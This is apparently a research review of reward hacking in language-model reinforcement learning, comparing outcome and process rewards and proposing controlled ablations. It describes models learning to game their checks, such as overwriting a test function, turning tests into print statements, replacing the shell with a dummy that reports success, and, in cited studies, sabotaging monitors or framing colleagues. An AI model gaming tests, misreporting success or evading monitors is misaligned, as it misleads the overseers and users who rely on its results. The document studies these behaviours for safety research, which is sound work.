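The experiment used supervised fine-tuning on selected answers, not reinforcement learning, and the researchers don't think the same mechanism explains hacking in today's leading models. The result still matters for the choice of reward, because an outcome reward that correctly rejects every hack gives full credit to a solution whose reasoning discusses at length how to hack. A grader of the reasoning could withhold that credit, although OpenAI's experience with penalizing "bad thoughts" suggests that a model might learn to hide them.

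### Tendencies that released models may inherit

A released reasoning model may have started from a checkpoint that already tended to hack. Developers often fine-tune on reasoning written by another model, as with the OLMo 3 pair, and keep the examples whose answers pass a check. This filter can't remove successful hacks, because they pass the check too. Khalifa and colleagues' 1.2% figure came from this procedure.

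Comparing models that share pretraining controls for differences in their pretraining data about reward hacking, but not for differences in their fine-tuning data. Comparing models from different developers controls for neither. Release date could also be a confounder, because newer models may have been trained on more text about reward hacking as more has been published.

Differences in the starting model or data could reverse a comparison between process-based and outcome-based training. If one laboratory applies an outcome reward to Llama-3.1-8B, which hardly hacked in Countdown-Code, and another applies a process reward to a Qwen model that has already learned from hacks, the outcome-trained model could easily look safer.

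Outcome rewards may still have contributed to the student's inherited hacking through its teacher, o4-mini, which had extensive reinforcement learning and may have learned to cheat there. A developer choosing a reward for the student should still count the inherited tendency as part of the starting point, because it will be there under either reward. But an estimate of how much hacking outcome rewards have caused across the industry should include it if o4-mini did learn to cheat that way.

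### When a tendency needs a reward

People who think outcome rewards cause hacking can reasonably reply that a starting tendency may be harmless until an outcome reward amplifies it. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in Countdown-Code fit this explanation very closely.

| Fine-tuning data | Hacking before reinforcement learning | Hacking after |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini's solutions without the hacks | Near 0% | Near 0% |
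| o4-mini's solutions, 1.2% of them hacks | Near 0% | 96% |

Either removing the hacks from the data or skipping the reinforcement learning would have prevented nearly all of the hacking. As with opportunity and propensity, the 96 points therefore cannot be divided into separate shares for the data and the reward.

The same pattern appeared outside the puzzle when Khalifa and colleagues tested models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Of Qwen3-8B's solutions that passed the visible tests, 3% did so by cheating after fine-tuning, compared with 17% after reinforcement learning on the puzzle. Hu and colleagues found something similar when they trained models in a toy environment that encouraged hacking. All of the models hacked more afterward, but those previously trained on text describing Claude as hacking reasoned about reward substantially more often, even though this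 tendency had been very weak before training in the environment.

Gupta and Joshi's arithmetic experiments help explain the amplification. A faulty checker accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "python", training reduced accuracy to 0.6%, versus 85.6% with a sound checker. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on the product of how often the starting model used the word and how much the word raised its reward. Lyu, Zhao and Qin similarly multiply habit by grader weakness.

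In other results, models hacked without an outcome reward at this stage. GPT-OSS exploited a quarter of the new cases after fine-tuning alone, and GPT-4o-mini hacked more after learning only from honest answers. An outcome reward also doesn't always amplify hacks a model has already seen. Llama-3.1-8B saw the same hacks as the Qwen models but kept solving the puzzle honestly.

Changing the reward also reduced hacking, as expected if the reward and the starting point work together. Khalifa and colleagues began from the version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had seen the hacks and cut the reward for each hack by 25%, 50% or 75%. Hacking fell below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. This reward still scored the submitted files, not the steps that led to them, so the improvement came from fixing a faulty outcome reward. The study did not test a process reward.

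## Same reward, different training settings

Two training runs with the same starting model, dataset and outcome reward can still produce models that behave differently. The runs can differ in how far training may move the model, what the prompts say, which loopholes the environment contains, and what safety training comes before or after. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that companies train their leading models with proprietary recipes, so most of the evidence comes from smaller open models. A setting confounds the comparison of process and outcome rewards only if it tends to differ between systems trained on process rewards and those trained on outcome rewards.

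### How far training moves the model

The KL penalty can keep a rare exploit from becoming common because it penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model. Suppose the reference model uses an exploit in 1 of every 1,000 attempts at a task. A model that uses it in 5% of attempts has a KL divergence of at least 0.15 on that task, and one that uses it in half of attempts has at least 2.8. Allowing a larger divergence lets the model exploit a flawed grader more, but it also allows more honest improvement.

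Movement can also make a learned grader less reliable, because the model starts to write responses unlike those the grader learned from. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. They treated one large reward model's score as the true reward and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they trained language models against the smaller ones, the true reward rose at first and then fell. It followed the curve

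$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the runs. The curve returns to the starting model's score at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

In those experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The true reward depended on how far the model had moved, with or without a penalty, although the researchers warned that this result might be sensitive to other training settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) restates the finding as a budget for how far the model can move before the true reward falls, and adds that this budget must depend on how many human comparisons the reward model learned from. Step labels are expensive, so a PRM trained on few of them may allow less movement than an ORM trained on many cheap outcome labels.

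Recent work gives little reason to rely on the KL penalty alone to prevent reward hacking. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models against small judges that score a response without reasoning first. The models' scores from these judges rose during training, while their scores from the stronger judge that the small ones imitated fell. KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 did not stop this. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from steering training toward models whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly. It also finds that resetting the reference model during training leads to such models, and that the reward model was more accurate for them. The resets in R1-Zero's training may therefore have done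 more than loosen its KL penalty, although that run used program checks, not a reward model.

Training probably changes process-trained and outcome-trained systems by different amounts. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that models can be optimized for much longer against rewards a program can verify than against learned models of human preference. Most step graders are also learned models, and the process-only run by Tan and colleagues collapsed after 600 training steps while the outcome run continued. An evaluator who compares a long outcome run with a short process run may attribute to the reward a difference that came from the extra training.

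This difference in length is a confounder if the process run was shorter because the developer ran out of money, but a mediator if the developer stopped it early because the step grader was failing.

Comparing the two models at the same KL divergence doesn't solve the problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning produces much more KL divergence than picking the best of many samples, for a similar gain in reward. They advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize. This matters because some process-based training, including Uesato and colleagues', selects good steps and trains the model to imitate them, while most outcome-based training uses reinforcement learning.

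Process rewards may also come with extra settings. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a setup that rewards partial progress but deducts 0.3 for circular reasoning that never reaches the answer and 0.5 for a missing answer box. The designers added the first deduction because models tend to repeat early steps that earn partial credit. An outcome-based run without these deductions would differ from this setup in its penalties as well as its type of reward.

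### Consistent hacking, inconsistent misalignment

The UK AI Security Institute varied the KL penalty in an environment with known loopholes. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained two OLMo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models on programming-contest problems. A model could pass without solving a problem, for example by ending the program before the tests ran or by returning an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. In the main setting, the prompt included a description of the hacks and an instruction not to use them.

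All four models learned to hack under most of the three penalties tested ($\beta$ = 0, 0.005 and 0.02). In a wider sweep on one model, lower penalties led to faster hacking. The optimal model in the earlier invented example hacked about 96% of the time even at $\beta=0.1$. Penalties this small therefore probably do little more than delay an exploit that a model has found.

The models' behavior outside coding was much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues tested, among other things, whether a model would disrupt a system that monitors it or frame a colleague for breaking the rules. They compared the hacking models with models trained the same way in environments with the loopholes closed. When the training prompt described the hacks, most models did worse on these two tests, but GPT-OSS 120B barely changed. When models instead learned about the hacks from invented documents, one OLMo 7B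 run framed the colleague 65% of the time, and a run with a different seed did so 39% of the time.

The KL penalty also seemed to affect how faithfully the models' written reasoning reflected their hacking, though only a few runs support this. If the effect is real, a process-based grader that reads the reasoning may find more or fewer hacks to punish depending on the KL penalty, even when the grader is unchanged.

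Differences between the GPT-OSS and OLMo results may come from the models' earlier training as well as from the new training. GPT-OSS had already been through OpenAI's post-training, while the OLMo models in the main setting had only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. Earlier reinforcement learning could hide hacking or interact with it, which is why *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies hacking in two older models.

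### Telling the model that hacking is acceptable

Golechha and colleagues were trying to reproduce a 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Anthropic had trained models on coding environments from its production training that were vulnerable to reward hacking. The models that learned to hack also behaved badly in unrelated situations, for example by cooperating with malicious actors or sabotaging safety research. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misbehavior "emergent misalignment."

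Anthropic then changed the training prompt to present hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic reported that this cut the wider misalignment by 75% to 90% and that the company had begun using the technique to train Claude. The models still hacked, and training still rewarded them for it.

Jose and Stastny reproduced this in an open setting in *Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026). They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, and the prompt included hints about the available hacks. Each condition had five runs, and the models that learned to hack did so nearly 100% of the time by the end. With no mitigation, these hacking models became clearly more misaligned than models trained in an environment without loopholes. When the training prompt called hacking aligned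 behavior, their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that never learned to hack.

The comparison resembles MONA's, in that the reward stays the same and another part of training changes. With $M_s$ for the rate of wider misalignment after training from a given checkpoint, and $r$ for the reward, the experiments estimate

$$M_s(r,\ \text{ordinary prompt})-M_s(r,\ \text{permissive prompt}).$$

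The reward determines which actions training reinforces, and the prompt affects what else the model learns from them. If the prompt forbids hacking, reinforcing a successful hack also reinforces disobedience, but if the prompt allows hacking, the same hack follows instructions. Evidence that outcome rewards reinforced hacks is therefore not enough to blame those rewards for sabotage or deception. Evaluators should also report exploit rates separately from wider misalignment, because one sentence in the prompt can change wider misalignment while exploit rates stay near 100%.

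The timing of the message matters too. Jose and Stastny trained the model beforehand on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model then spoke favorably of hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than the model trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

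#### Does the prompt remove the misalignment or hide it?

Researchers train with the permissive prompt and test without it. *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* objects that changing the prompt can itself make a model show less of what it learned, whatever the prompt said. As a control, the paper reworded the prompt during training so that the model couldn't tie the behavior to one exact phrase. This weakened the effect of changing the prompt, but it also brought back more of the unwanted behavior.

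Dubiński and colleagues found hidden misalignment of this kind in experiments with supervised fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers under a prompt that allowed them. When tested with the same prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if its training answers came from another model, and 11.6% of the time if they came from GPT-4.1 itself. In a different model, training on written reasoning also reduced hidden misalignment. Reinforcement learning uses a model's own responses, and Anthropic's runs included reasoning, so both results suggest that Anthropic's models had less hidden misalignment than the models in these experiments.

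Other tests of the technique gave weaker results. Golechha and colleagues tried six prompt variants on OLMo 7B, and the model learned to hack under all of them, soonest when the prompt asked it to. The permissive prompts had no clear benefit and produced the most misalignment on the two tests about monitoring and framing a colleague. Anthropic separately found that training for more epochs (passes through the data) sometimes weakened the technique's effect.

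The 75% to 90% reduction may therefore overstate how much misalignment the prompt prevented. But even if some misalignment still depends on the prompt, the reward alone doesn't determine when it appears.

Within one company, a process run and an outcome run could easily use the same instructions, since neither reward requires different ones. Instructions are more likely to confound comparisons between companies. If Anthropic uses permissive prompts and a competitor doesn't, wider misalignment could be lower in Anthropic's models even if both companies train on the same reward. The exploit rate might be higher, since models learned to hack sooner when the prompt encouraged it.

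### Opening and closing the loophole

OpenAI's coding run lacked a comparison run with the same outcome reward and no loophole. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduces an environment that allows this comparison. Qwen3-4B must solve programming problems, and a function called run_tests checks its code. When the loophole is open, the model can write its own run_tests, which replaces the real one. The prompt includes the function's name but not the fact that the model can replace it.

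Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts. After 200 steps of training with the loophole open, it hacked in about 79% of attempts in an environment with the loophole. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the function. Models trained on the same problems with the loophole closed hacked in about 0% of attempts in the same environment. The function had different names in the evaluation, so the models had not just memorized run_tests.

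These results give a much cleaner estimate of a loophole's effect than OpenAI's patches could, because all the models started from the same checkpoint and were rewarded for passing tests under the same rule. Thaman's hardened sandbox, by contrast, closed exploits only after training. Qwen3-4B learned almost no hacking of this kind from an outcome reward without the loophole.

The same experiments show that a single run can be misleading. The researchers also penalized responses that a monitor flagged as hacks. With a perfectly accurate monitor, hacking stayed near zero. With a 90% accurate monitor, hacking averaged 15% over three runs, but only one run had learned to hack. Across the interventions with monitors, most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a rate of 40% to 60%. A researcher comparing one process-based run with one outcome-based run could see a gap that large by chance.

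#### Gaps that training does not exploit

Training with a flawed test suite doesn't always teach a model to exploit it. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 programming tasks in two arms that differed only in their test suites. One arm used the original suite, which has about three tests per task and often accepts wrong programs. The other used a replacement with about 105 tests per task. Both arms used the same five random seeds, and Zhang preregistered the main analyses.

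After 400 steps, the model trained on the stronger tests passed only 0.20 percentage points more held-out tasks, and the analysis ruled out a gap above 0.75 points. The original suite rewarded wrong programs throughout training, and about half of those that Zhang audited contained real bugs, but the share of wrong programs did not grow. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, so Zhang concludes that the tests rewarded existing errors and that the model had not learned to exploit the tests. Two other small models gave similar results.

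One likely reason for the contrast is that replacing run_tests works on every problem, so each success reinforces a trick the model can use again on the next task. A wrong program that passes three weak tests usually works only on its own task. In Zhang's largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. The models also differed in size, so the kind of loophole may not explain the whole contrast.

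EleutherAI saw a similar result with its exploitable graders. The gap between the scores from a faulty grader and a sound one grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the faulty grader missed. Counting every wrong program that passes as a hack would therefore overstate how much hacking the model learned from the outcome reward.

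Process-trained and outcome-trained systems very likely have different loopholes available during training. Outcome-trained coding agents run programs in environments with files, tests and command lines. Most models in process-reward experiments write mathematics solutions and have no test function to replace. If the coding agents hack more, the environment alone could explain the difference. To rule this out, a researcher would have to give both models the same tools and the same loophole, even though using the loophole would raise the process reward only if the step grader approved of it.

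### Learning to hack without hints

Models can also learn to hack without becoming broadly misaligned. In another 2026 experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B in a varied set of coding environments, with no KL penalty and without telling the models about the hacks. The models found the hacks themselves, and GPT-OSS at one point replaced the computer's command shell with a dummy program that always reported success. Both models then hacked more in some unfamiliar environments.

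Scores stayed close to zero on the six tests of wider misalignment from Anthropic's study, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed both before and after the training. The researchers also told GPT-OSS during training that hacking would be terrible and evil, the opposite of a permissive prompt. Hacking fell briefly and then recovered, but again the model did not become more misaligned elsewhere. If rewarded disobedience always taught a model to misbehave broadly, training with this prompt should have increased misalignment elsewhere.

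| Experiment | Models | How they learned about the hacks | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 study | Anthropic's own | Prompts or invented documents | Strong |
| Golechha and colleagues | OLMo 3, GPT-OSS | Prompts or invented documents | Inconsistent |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Hints in the prompt | Clear increase |
| Varied coding environments | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B | Their own attempts | Near zero |

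The hints may explain some of the pattern in the table, because the only experiment without them found almost no wider misalignment. The choice of model may also explain part of it, because GPT-OSS 120B barely changed in the Institute's experiment even when its prompt described the hacks. Both models can still become misaligned, as they did after supervised fine-tuning on insecure code. The variety of the environments may matter too. If a model needs many different tricks, it may learn a set of tricks rather than the more general lesson about itself that it might learn from repeating one.

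Researchers add hints mainly to make models find hacks quickly, so hints are unlikely to differ systematically between commercial systems trained with process rewards and those trained with outcome rewards. The variety of training environments may well differ, because developers who check results with a program can train on many kinds of task without labeling the steps for each.

### Safety training and the environment

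Safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful behavior, could weaken the effect of a flawed reward. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) examined this in 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The reward was a judge's estimate of how satisfied a simulated user would be. Half of the users wanted something harmful, such as encouragement to drink, or political agreement instead of a balanced answer. A model could raise its score by exploiting these users or by safer means, such as asking them questions.

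In an environment where the model played a therapist, larger models exploited vulnerable users less (the correlation with size was −0.84). Larger models exploited them more in a similar environment where a general chatbot gave advice (0.81), and also when discussing politics (0.72). The correlation with size therefore changed sign even though the training method and the kind of reward were the same.

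The paper's title says that the direction of safety training's effect depends on the environment, but the paper measures a reversal in the effect of model size. Its direct evidence about safety training comes from the therapy environment, where two 7-billion-parameter models that had only been pretrained learned to exploit users heavily, while chat models of the same size did so little or not at all. This is good evidence that safety training protected the chat models in that environment, but it doesn't show that safety training made models worse in the other two.

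Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal by making the advice environment more like the therapy one. When the prompt told the model that it was a therapist, larger models were no longer more exploitative. They came close to being safer than smaller ones, as in the therapy environment, only when the prompt also described the user as vulnerable and both groups of users wrote in the same style. Larger models seem to have been better at both following explicit cues for caution and noticing which users wanted approval.

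Safety training can protect a model during reinforcement learning by making harmful responses too rare for training to reinforce. But a model that starts with no exploitation can still learn it. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model resisted for half of its therapy training, then overtook two smaller models in exploitation. A stronger incentive can also overcome the protection. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, training that rewarded hacks raised the hacking rate of an ordinary GPT-OSS 20B from 3% to 38% on one set of impossible coding tests. Models that had first learned a rule against gaming evaluations still learned to hack, and adding a reward for following their rules didn't reduce the hacking. Monitors also caught fewer of their hacks.

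Later safety training can change where misalignment appears. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training in Anthropic's 2025 study removed misalignment in tests that resembled ordinary chat, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

Process-trained and outcome-trained systems often differ in how much safety training they received, and which received more depends on the systems an evaluator compares. Commercial reasoning models trained with outcome rewards usually get extensive safety training, while many process-reward experiments use small base models with none. Comparing the two could make outcome rewards look safer than they are, especially on chat-style tests. Comparing R1-Zero, which had outcome rewards and no safety training, with a finished commercial model would have the opposite effect.

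## Which ablations would isolate the reward

Copies of one checkpoint, trained with different rewards, share their earlier safety training and fine-tuning data. The experimenter can also give every copy the same prompts, environments, optimizer, KL penalty and number of tokens to generate. It is harder to split "process versus outcome" into changes small enough to interpret, and to decide which points in different runs to compare.

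### A checkpoint with no earlier reinforcement learning

If the shared checkpoint has already had outcome-based reinforcement learning, every arm, including the process arm, inherits what the model learned there. Inherited hacks could then make the process and outcome arms look alike. The experiment would still answer the narrower question of how changing the reward affects a model already trained on outcome rewards.

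*From Rebound to Remedy* avoids the confound of earlier reinforcement learning by using Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which it places in the last generation of models before reinforcement learning on checkable results became routine. The models trained on programming problems and could rewrite the function that tested their code, though no prompt suggested it. Afterward, Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9% of test episodes and Llama in 78.9%, so heavy hacking doesn't require earlier reinforcement learning. Two Qwen3 models that had been through such training ended at 79.0% and 75.2%, but we can't tell from this comparison what the earlier training contributed, because the models also come from different developers. Running the same experimental arms from OLMo 3 checkpoints saved before and after its reinforcement learning would be a better test of that contribution.

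Khalifa and colleagues found that a checkpoint without reinforcement learning may still have learned hacks from another model's solutions. The safest starting point is probably a base model with public training data, fine-tuned on a small set of human-checked solutions. Sampling this model several thousand times before reinforcement learning would show which exploits it already uses. Zhang similarly sampled untrained models to find errors they already made.

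An ablation of the reward should start its runs from copies of one checkpoint, rather than from different checkpoints that hack equally often. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on two different mixtures of correct solutions, hacks and rejected answers, then applied the same reinforcement learning to both. The model had to work out a 12-digit answer, but the grader checked only the last two digits, and a hint in the prompt was correct only in those two. With both mixtures, the grader ended up accepting about 99% of answers, of which at most about 2% were correct. They write that this comparison "does not isolate the effect of the initial composition", because a different mixture also changes how the model responds to later updates.

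Their theory makes the point precisely. Let $q$ be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Let $s_H$, $s_G$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make hacks, correct answers and rejected answers more likely. Under idealized training with very small steps, the share of hacks grows exactly when

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0.$$

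The right-hand term is never negative and grows with $q$. The left-hand term can have either sign, depending on whether an update that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors hacks over correct answers. Two checkpoints with the same $q$ can therefore move in opposite directions under the same reward.

### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose the task is to repair a program in exactly four steps, so that a model can't earn more by adding steps. The tests have one loophole that takes a single step to exploit and another that takes two. Hidden tests, which never affect the reward, show whether the repaired program works. The experiment has five arms, ranging from a pure outcome reward to step approval, and each differs from the one above it in a single respect.

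| Arm | Score | Credit for a step | Question answered by comparing it with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | A program runs the tests at the end | Whole episode | (starting point) |
| ORM | A learned model scores the result at the end | Whole episode | Does it matter whether a program or a learned model grades? |
| PRM, paid at the end | Sum of a learned model's four step scores | Whole episode | Does it matter whether results or steps determine the score? |
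| PRM, paid at each step | The same four scores, each paid at once | Its own score and later ones | Does it matter when the score arrives? |
| PRM, short credit | The same four scores, each paid at once | Its own score only | Does it matter how far credit travels? |

The outcome reward model (ORM) is trained on the results of the same faulty tests, and the process reward model (PRM) is trained on human labels of individual steps. Both start from the same model and train on the same episodes, so only the labels differ, as in the smaller comparison by Lightman and colleagues. The PRM scores each step before any tests run.

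The two middle PRM arms should behave almost identically. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, their average update is the same, because a score the model has already received doesn't depend on what it does next. Crediting a later step with that score only adds noise. A large gap between these arms would suggest an effect of the optimizer or chance, so comparing them is a useful check on the rest of the experiment.

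A chain of single changes can miss interactions. Shortening the credit might reduce hacking when people's judgments determine the step scores, but not when predicted results do. Two more arms can test this by paying each step the change in the ORM's prediction, with long credit in one and short credit in the other. The interaction is

$$\big(Y_{\text{ORM, long}}-Y_{\text{ORM, short}}\big)-\big(Y_{\text{PRM, long}}-Y_{\text{PRM, short}}\big),$$

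where each $Y$ is an exploit rate. If short credit lowers the rate by 2 points with the ORM and by 20 with the PRM, the interaction is −18 points, and nearly all the benefit of short credit depends on keeping predicted results out of the step scores. MONA's loan experiment hints at such an interaction, but it had no arm that combined simulated outcomes with long credit.

A complete design would cross all four choices, giving 16 arms, but some of them make little sense. An end-of-episode score with no credit passed back to earlier steps trains only the last step, and a program can rarely judge a plan.

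Crossing factors is worth the extra work because it can separate their effects. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a very small transformer (about 100,000 parameters) to multiply single digits, using a grader that accepted some wrong answers. They independently varied how many wrong answers the grader accepted for each problem and how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. Sharing explained 43% of the variance in how much hacking changed, and the number of accepted wrong answers explained 12%. If they had raised both together, they could easily have attributed the effect to the grader's error rate when it came mostly from sharing.

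Using the same optimizer in every arm doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. A sum of four step scores has a different scale from a single pass or fail, so the same learning rate can produce a small update in one arm and a large one in another. When all 64 problems shared a wrong answer, training at a learning rate of 0.001 raised the hacked share of rewarded answers by an average of 3 percentage points. At 0.003, the share rose by 60 points. Each arm needs to be run at several learning rates, and the rule for choosing among them must not use the hidden tests. Li and colleagues chose the smallest rate whose final reward came within 0.001 of the best.

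An experimenter with a small budget could start by running only the top and bottom rows of the table. If the results differ, running the middle rows can show which change caused the difference. If they don't, two of the changes might still have large effects that cancel out. For example, a learned grader may be easier to fool, while assigning credit over a short horizon means the model isn't rewarded for setting up a later hack.

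### Control arms

The most informative control keeps the outcome reward and closes the loophole. *From Rebound to Remedy* includes this control for Phi-4-mini and Llama, which had no access to the test function during training. When the final test gave them access, Phi-4-mini hacked in 2.5% of episodes and Llama in 1.9%. The process arms need the same control. Otherwise, a low exploit rate under the PRM could mean either that the PRM discourages hacks or that it teaches the model so little that the loophole hardly matters.

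It also matters which loophole the experimenter closes. In the multiplication experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of grading errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. The repair that matters most removes mistakes that the model already makes on many problems.

Process rewards might also reduce hacking by rewarding honest work sooner, even if they never detect a hack. *From Rebound to Remedy* found that its models returned to hacking when they got too little reward from correct solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama still went back to hacking. Limiting how many correct solutions could contribute to each update made both models hack earlier. Step scores reward partial progress, so they may have the same effect as easier problems. Running the outcome arm on easy and hard problems would show how much of a process reward's apparent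 benefit could come from rewarding honest work sooner.

A random-reward arm gives rewards at random, at the same average rate as the tests arm. Random rewards can change some models a great deal, so if hacking also rises in this arm, the information in the outcome reward can't be the whole explanation.

Another arm fine-tunes a fresh copy of the checkpoint on every response from the tests arm, including the failures, without any reinforcement learning. This shows whether imitating those responses is enough to produce hacking, or whether the model must also receive the reward. Keeping only the rewarded responses would bring the outcome reward back in as a filter. The reward still influences the complete set, since later responses come from a model it has already changed. Both arms must start from the same model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the supervised experiments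 used GPT-4o, the reinforcement learning used o3-mini, and the prompts weren't identical, so a difference between the methods there could have several causes.

The optimum of the KL-penalized objective can serve as a control that needs no training. At this optimum, two responses with the same reward have the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model produces one hack for every 50 honest solutions to a problem, and the tests accept both. Training to the optimum makes both more common but leaves the ratio at 1 to 50. If a process reward gives the hack 0.5 less in total and $\beta=0.1$, the ratio falls by a factor of $e^{5}$, to about 1 to 7,400. Li and colleagues use this optimum as their null model, and departures from it show what the path of training added. They calculate the share of hacks for each problem before averaging. Pooling all accepted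 answers would give more weight to problems whose acceptance rate has risen, and in their setting this alone would have raised the apparent share of hacks by almost 6 percentage points.

### Equal compute, equal distance or equal skill

Two training runs that start from the same model soon differ in how far they have moved from it and how well they solve tasks. An experimenter can compare them after the same amount of compute, at the same KL divergence from the starting model, or at the same true performance, but can rarely match all three at once. In the invented data below, "solved" means that a program passes the hidden tests.

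| Training steps | Outcome arm: KL / solved / exploit rate | Process arm: KL / solved / exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 / 40% / 2% | 1 / 30% / 1% |
| 200 | 5 / 50% / 5% | 2 / 35% / 2% |
| 400 | 12 / 55% / 12% | 5 / 40% / 5% |

The same data can make outcome rewards look worse than process rewards, equal to them or better, depending on whether the two arms are compared at equal training steps, KL divergence or task success. After 400 steps, the outcome arm hacks in 12% of episodes and the process arm in 5%. At a KL divergence of 5, both hack in 5%. When both solve 40% of tasks, the outcome arm hacks in 2% and the process arm in 5%.

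These verdicts don't contradict each other. A developer who has compute for 400 steps and will release the resulting model should prefer the process reward if hacking is the main concern, even though performance is 15 points lower. A developer who needs a model that solves 40% of tasks should stop the outcome run after 100 steps. Matching on KL divergence tests whether one reward produces more hacking for the same amount of change. In this example neither does, and the outcome arm changes faster. That comparison is the hardest to interpret, given Gao, Schulman and Hilton's warning about comparing methods by KL divergence.

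Matching on skill removes any part of the reward's effect that works through skill. This is a problem for anyone who wants the total effect, so the comparison at equal compute should come first. It is also the only one of the three comparisons in which the arms are designed to differ only in the reward. The other two select checkpoints by something that training has already changed. For instance, when each arm reaches 40% solved, the process arm has trained for four times as long as the outcome arm. Checkpoints with equal scores can also differ in potential, as Mao and colleagues found with two OLMo checkpoints.

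Making an exploit easy during evaluation is a better way to measure propensity than matching models on skill, because experimenters can set a model's opportunity but not its skill. If a directory listing plainly shows that the test file is writable, and one command is enough to change it, nearly any coding model can carry out the exploit. The difference between the arms in these episodes then mostly reflects propensity, though the ordinary evaluation is still necessary for harder exploits.

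The experimenter should fix the matching rule before looking at misbehavior. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, models with graders that rewarded good answers reached their maximum reward early, and the researchers chose a checkpoint from shortly afterward. One run with a grader that rewarded bad answers collapsed before earning much reward, and the researchers picked its checkpoint arbitrarily. Such choices are hard to avoid in exploratory work, but they could determine the result of a comparison between rewards.

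### What to count

An exploit rate that counts only successful hacks can miss the start of the behavior. From the first training step, many responses in *From Rebound to Remedy* tried to rewrite the tests, but most attempts failed because the rewritten tests still contained checks that the model's own code couldn't pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems. They then went back to rewriting the tests, replacing the checks with print statements that always succeeded. Both models followed this pattern in all five seeds. An evaluation at step 20 alone would have suggested that the models had stopped cheating.

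*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 173,561 coding attempts by a Qwen model two separate labels. One records whether the final files contain a shortcut, such as a deleted test or a hard-coded answer. The other records whether the shortcut also got the program past the visible tests even though it failed the hidden ones. At first the researchers sent an attempt to the judge only if it had passed the visible tests or changed them, but they later found failed shortcuts among the remaining attempts. Judging all attempts of those kinds added 8,413 cases, about a quarter of the final total.

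An attempted exploit can also fail to help a model win for reasons unrelated to training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, reading a planted solution file reliably helped models win, but triggering a bug in a game's rules often helped little. If the evaluator counted only wins, an arm that learned to trigger such bugs would look safe. The log should also record which exploits were available in each episode and whether the model came across them.

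The training reward can't serve as the measure of correctness. Moya and colleagues prove that if the grader accepts some wrong answers, even a complete record of prompts, responses, rewards and updates can't reveal this, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Some outside check is therefore necessary, but it needn't cover every response. They also tested a training method that uses audits of accepted answers to reduce hacks. With about 72 audits per run, a quarter of the full number, the trained model still got 95.2% of test answers right.

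Process arms need a further measure, because counting only edited tests and early exits would miss models that game a step grader, like the video-editing agents in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*. A single definition for all arms could count any response that scores well under its own arm's reward but that a careful reviewer would reject as gaming the score. The reviewer would not know which arm produced the response, and would have to separate gaming from honest mistakes that the grader missed.

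Evaluators also have to hold the sampling settings fixed. Khalifa and colleagues' most hack-prone model cheated in 96.3% of attempts when it always chose the most likely next token, and in 85.0% when it sampled at a temperature of 1. The tests should include tasks unlike those used in training, with loopholes the model hasn't seen, because a habit of rewriting one function may have no effect on other tasks. Hacking can appear late, so evaluators should test checkpoints throughout the run. Zhang extended training from 400 to 800 steps in two model families to look for a late increase in wrongly rewarded programs, and found none. However, with only three seeds per arm, the analysis of one family had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points.

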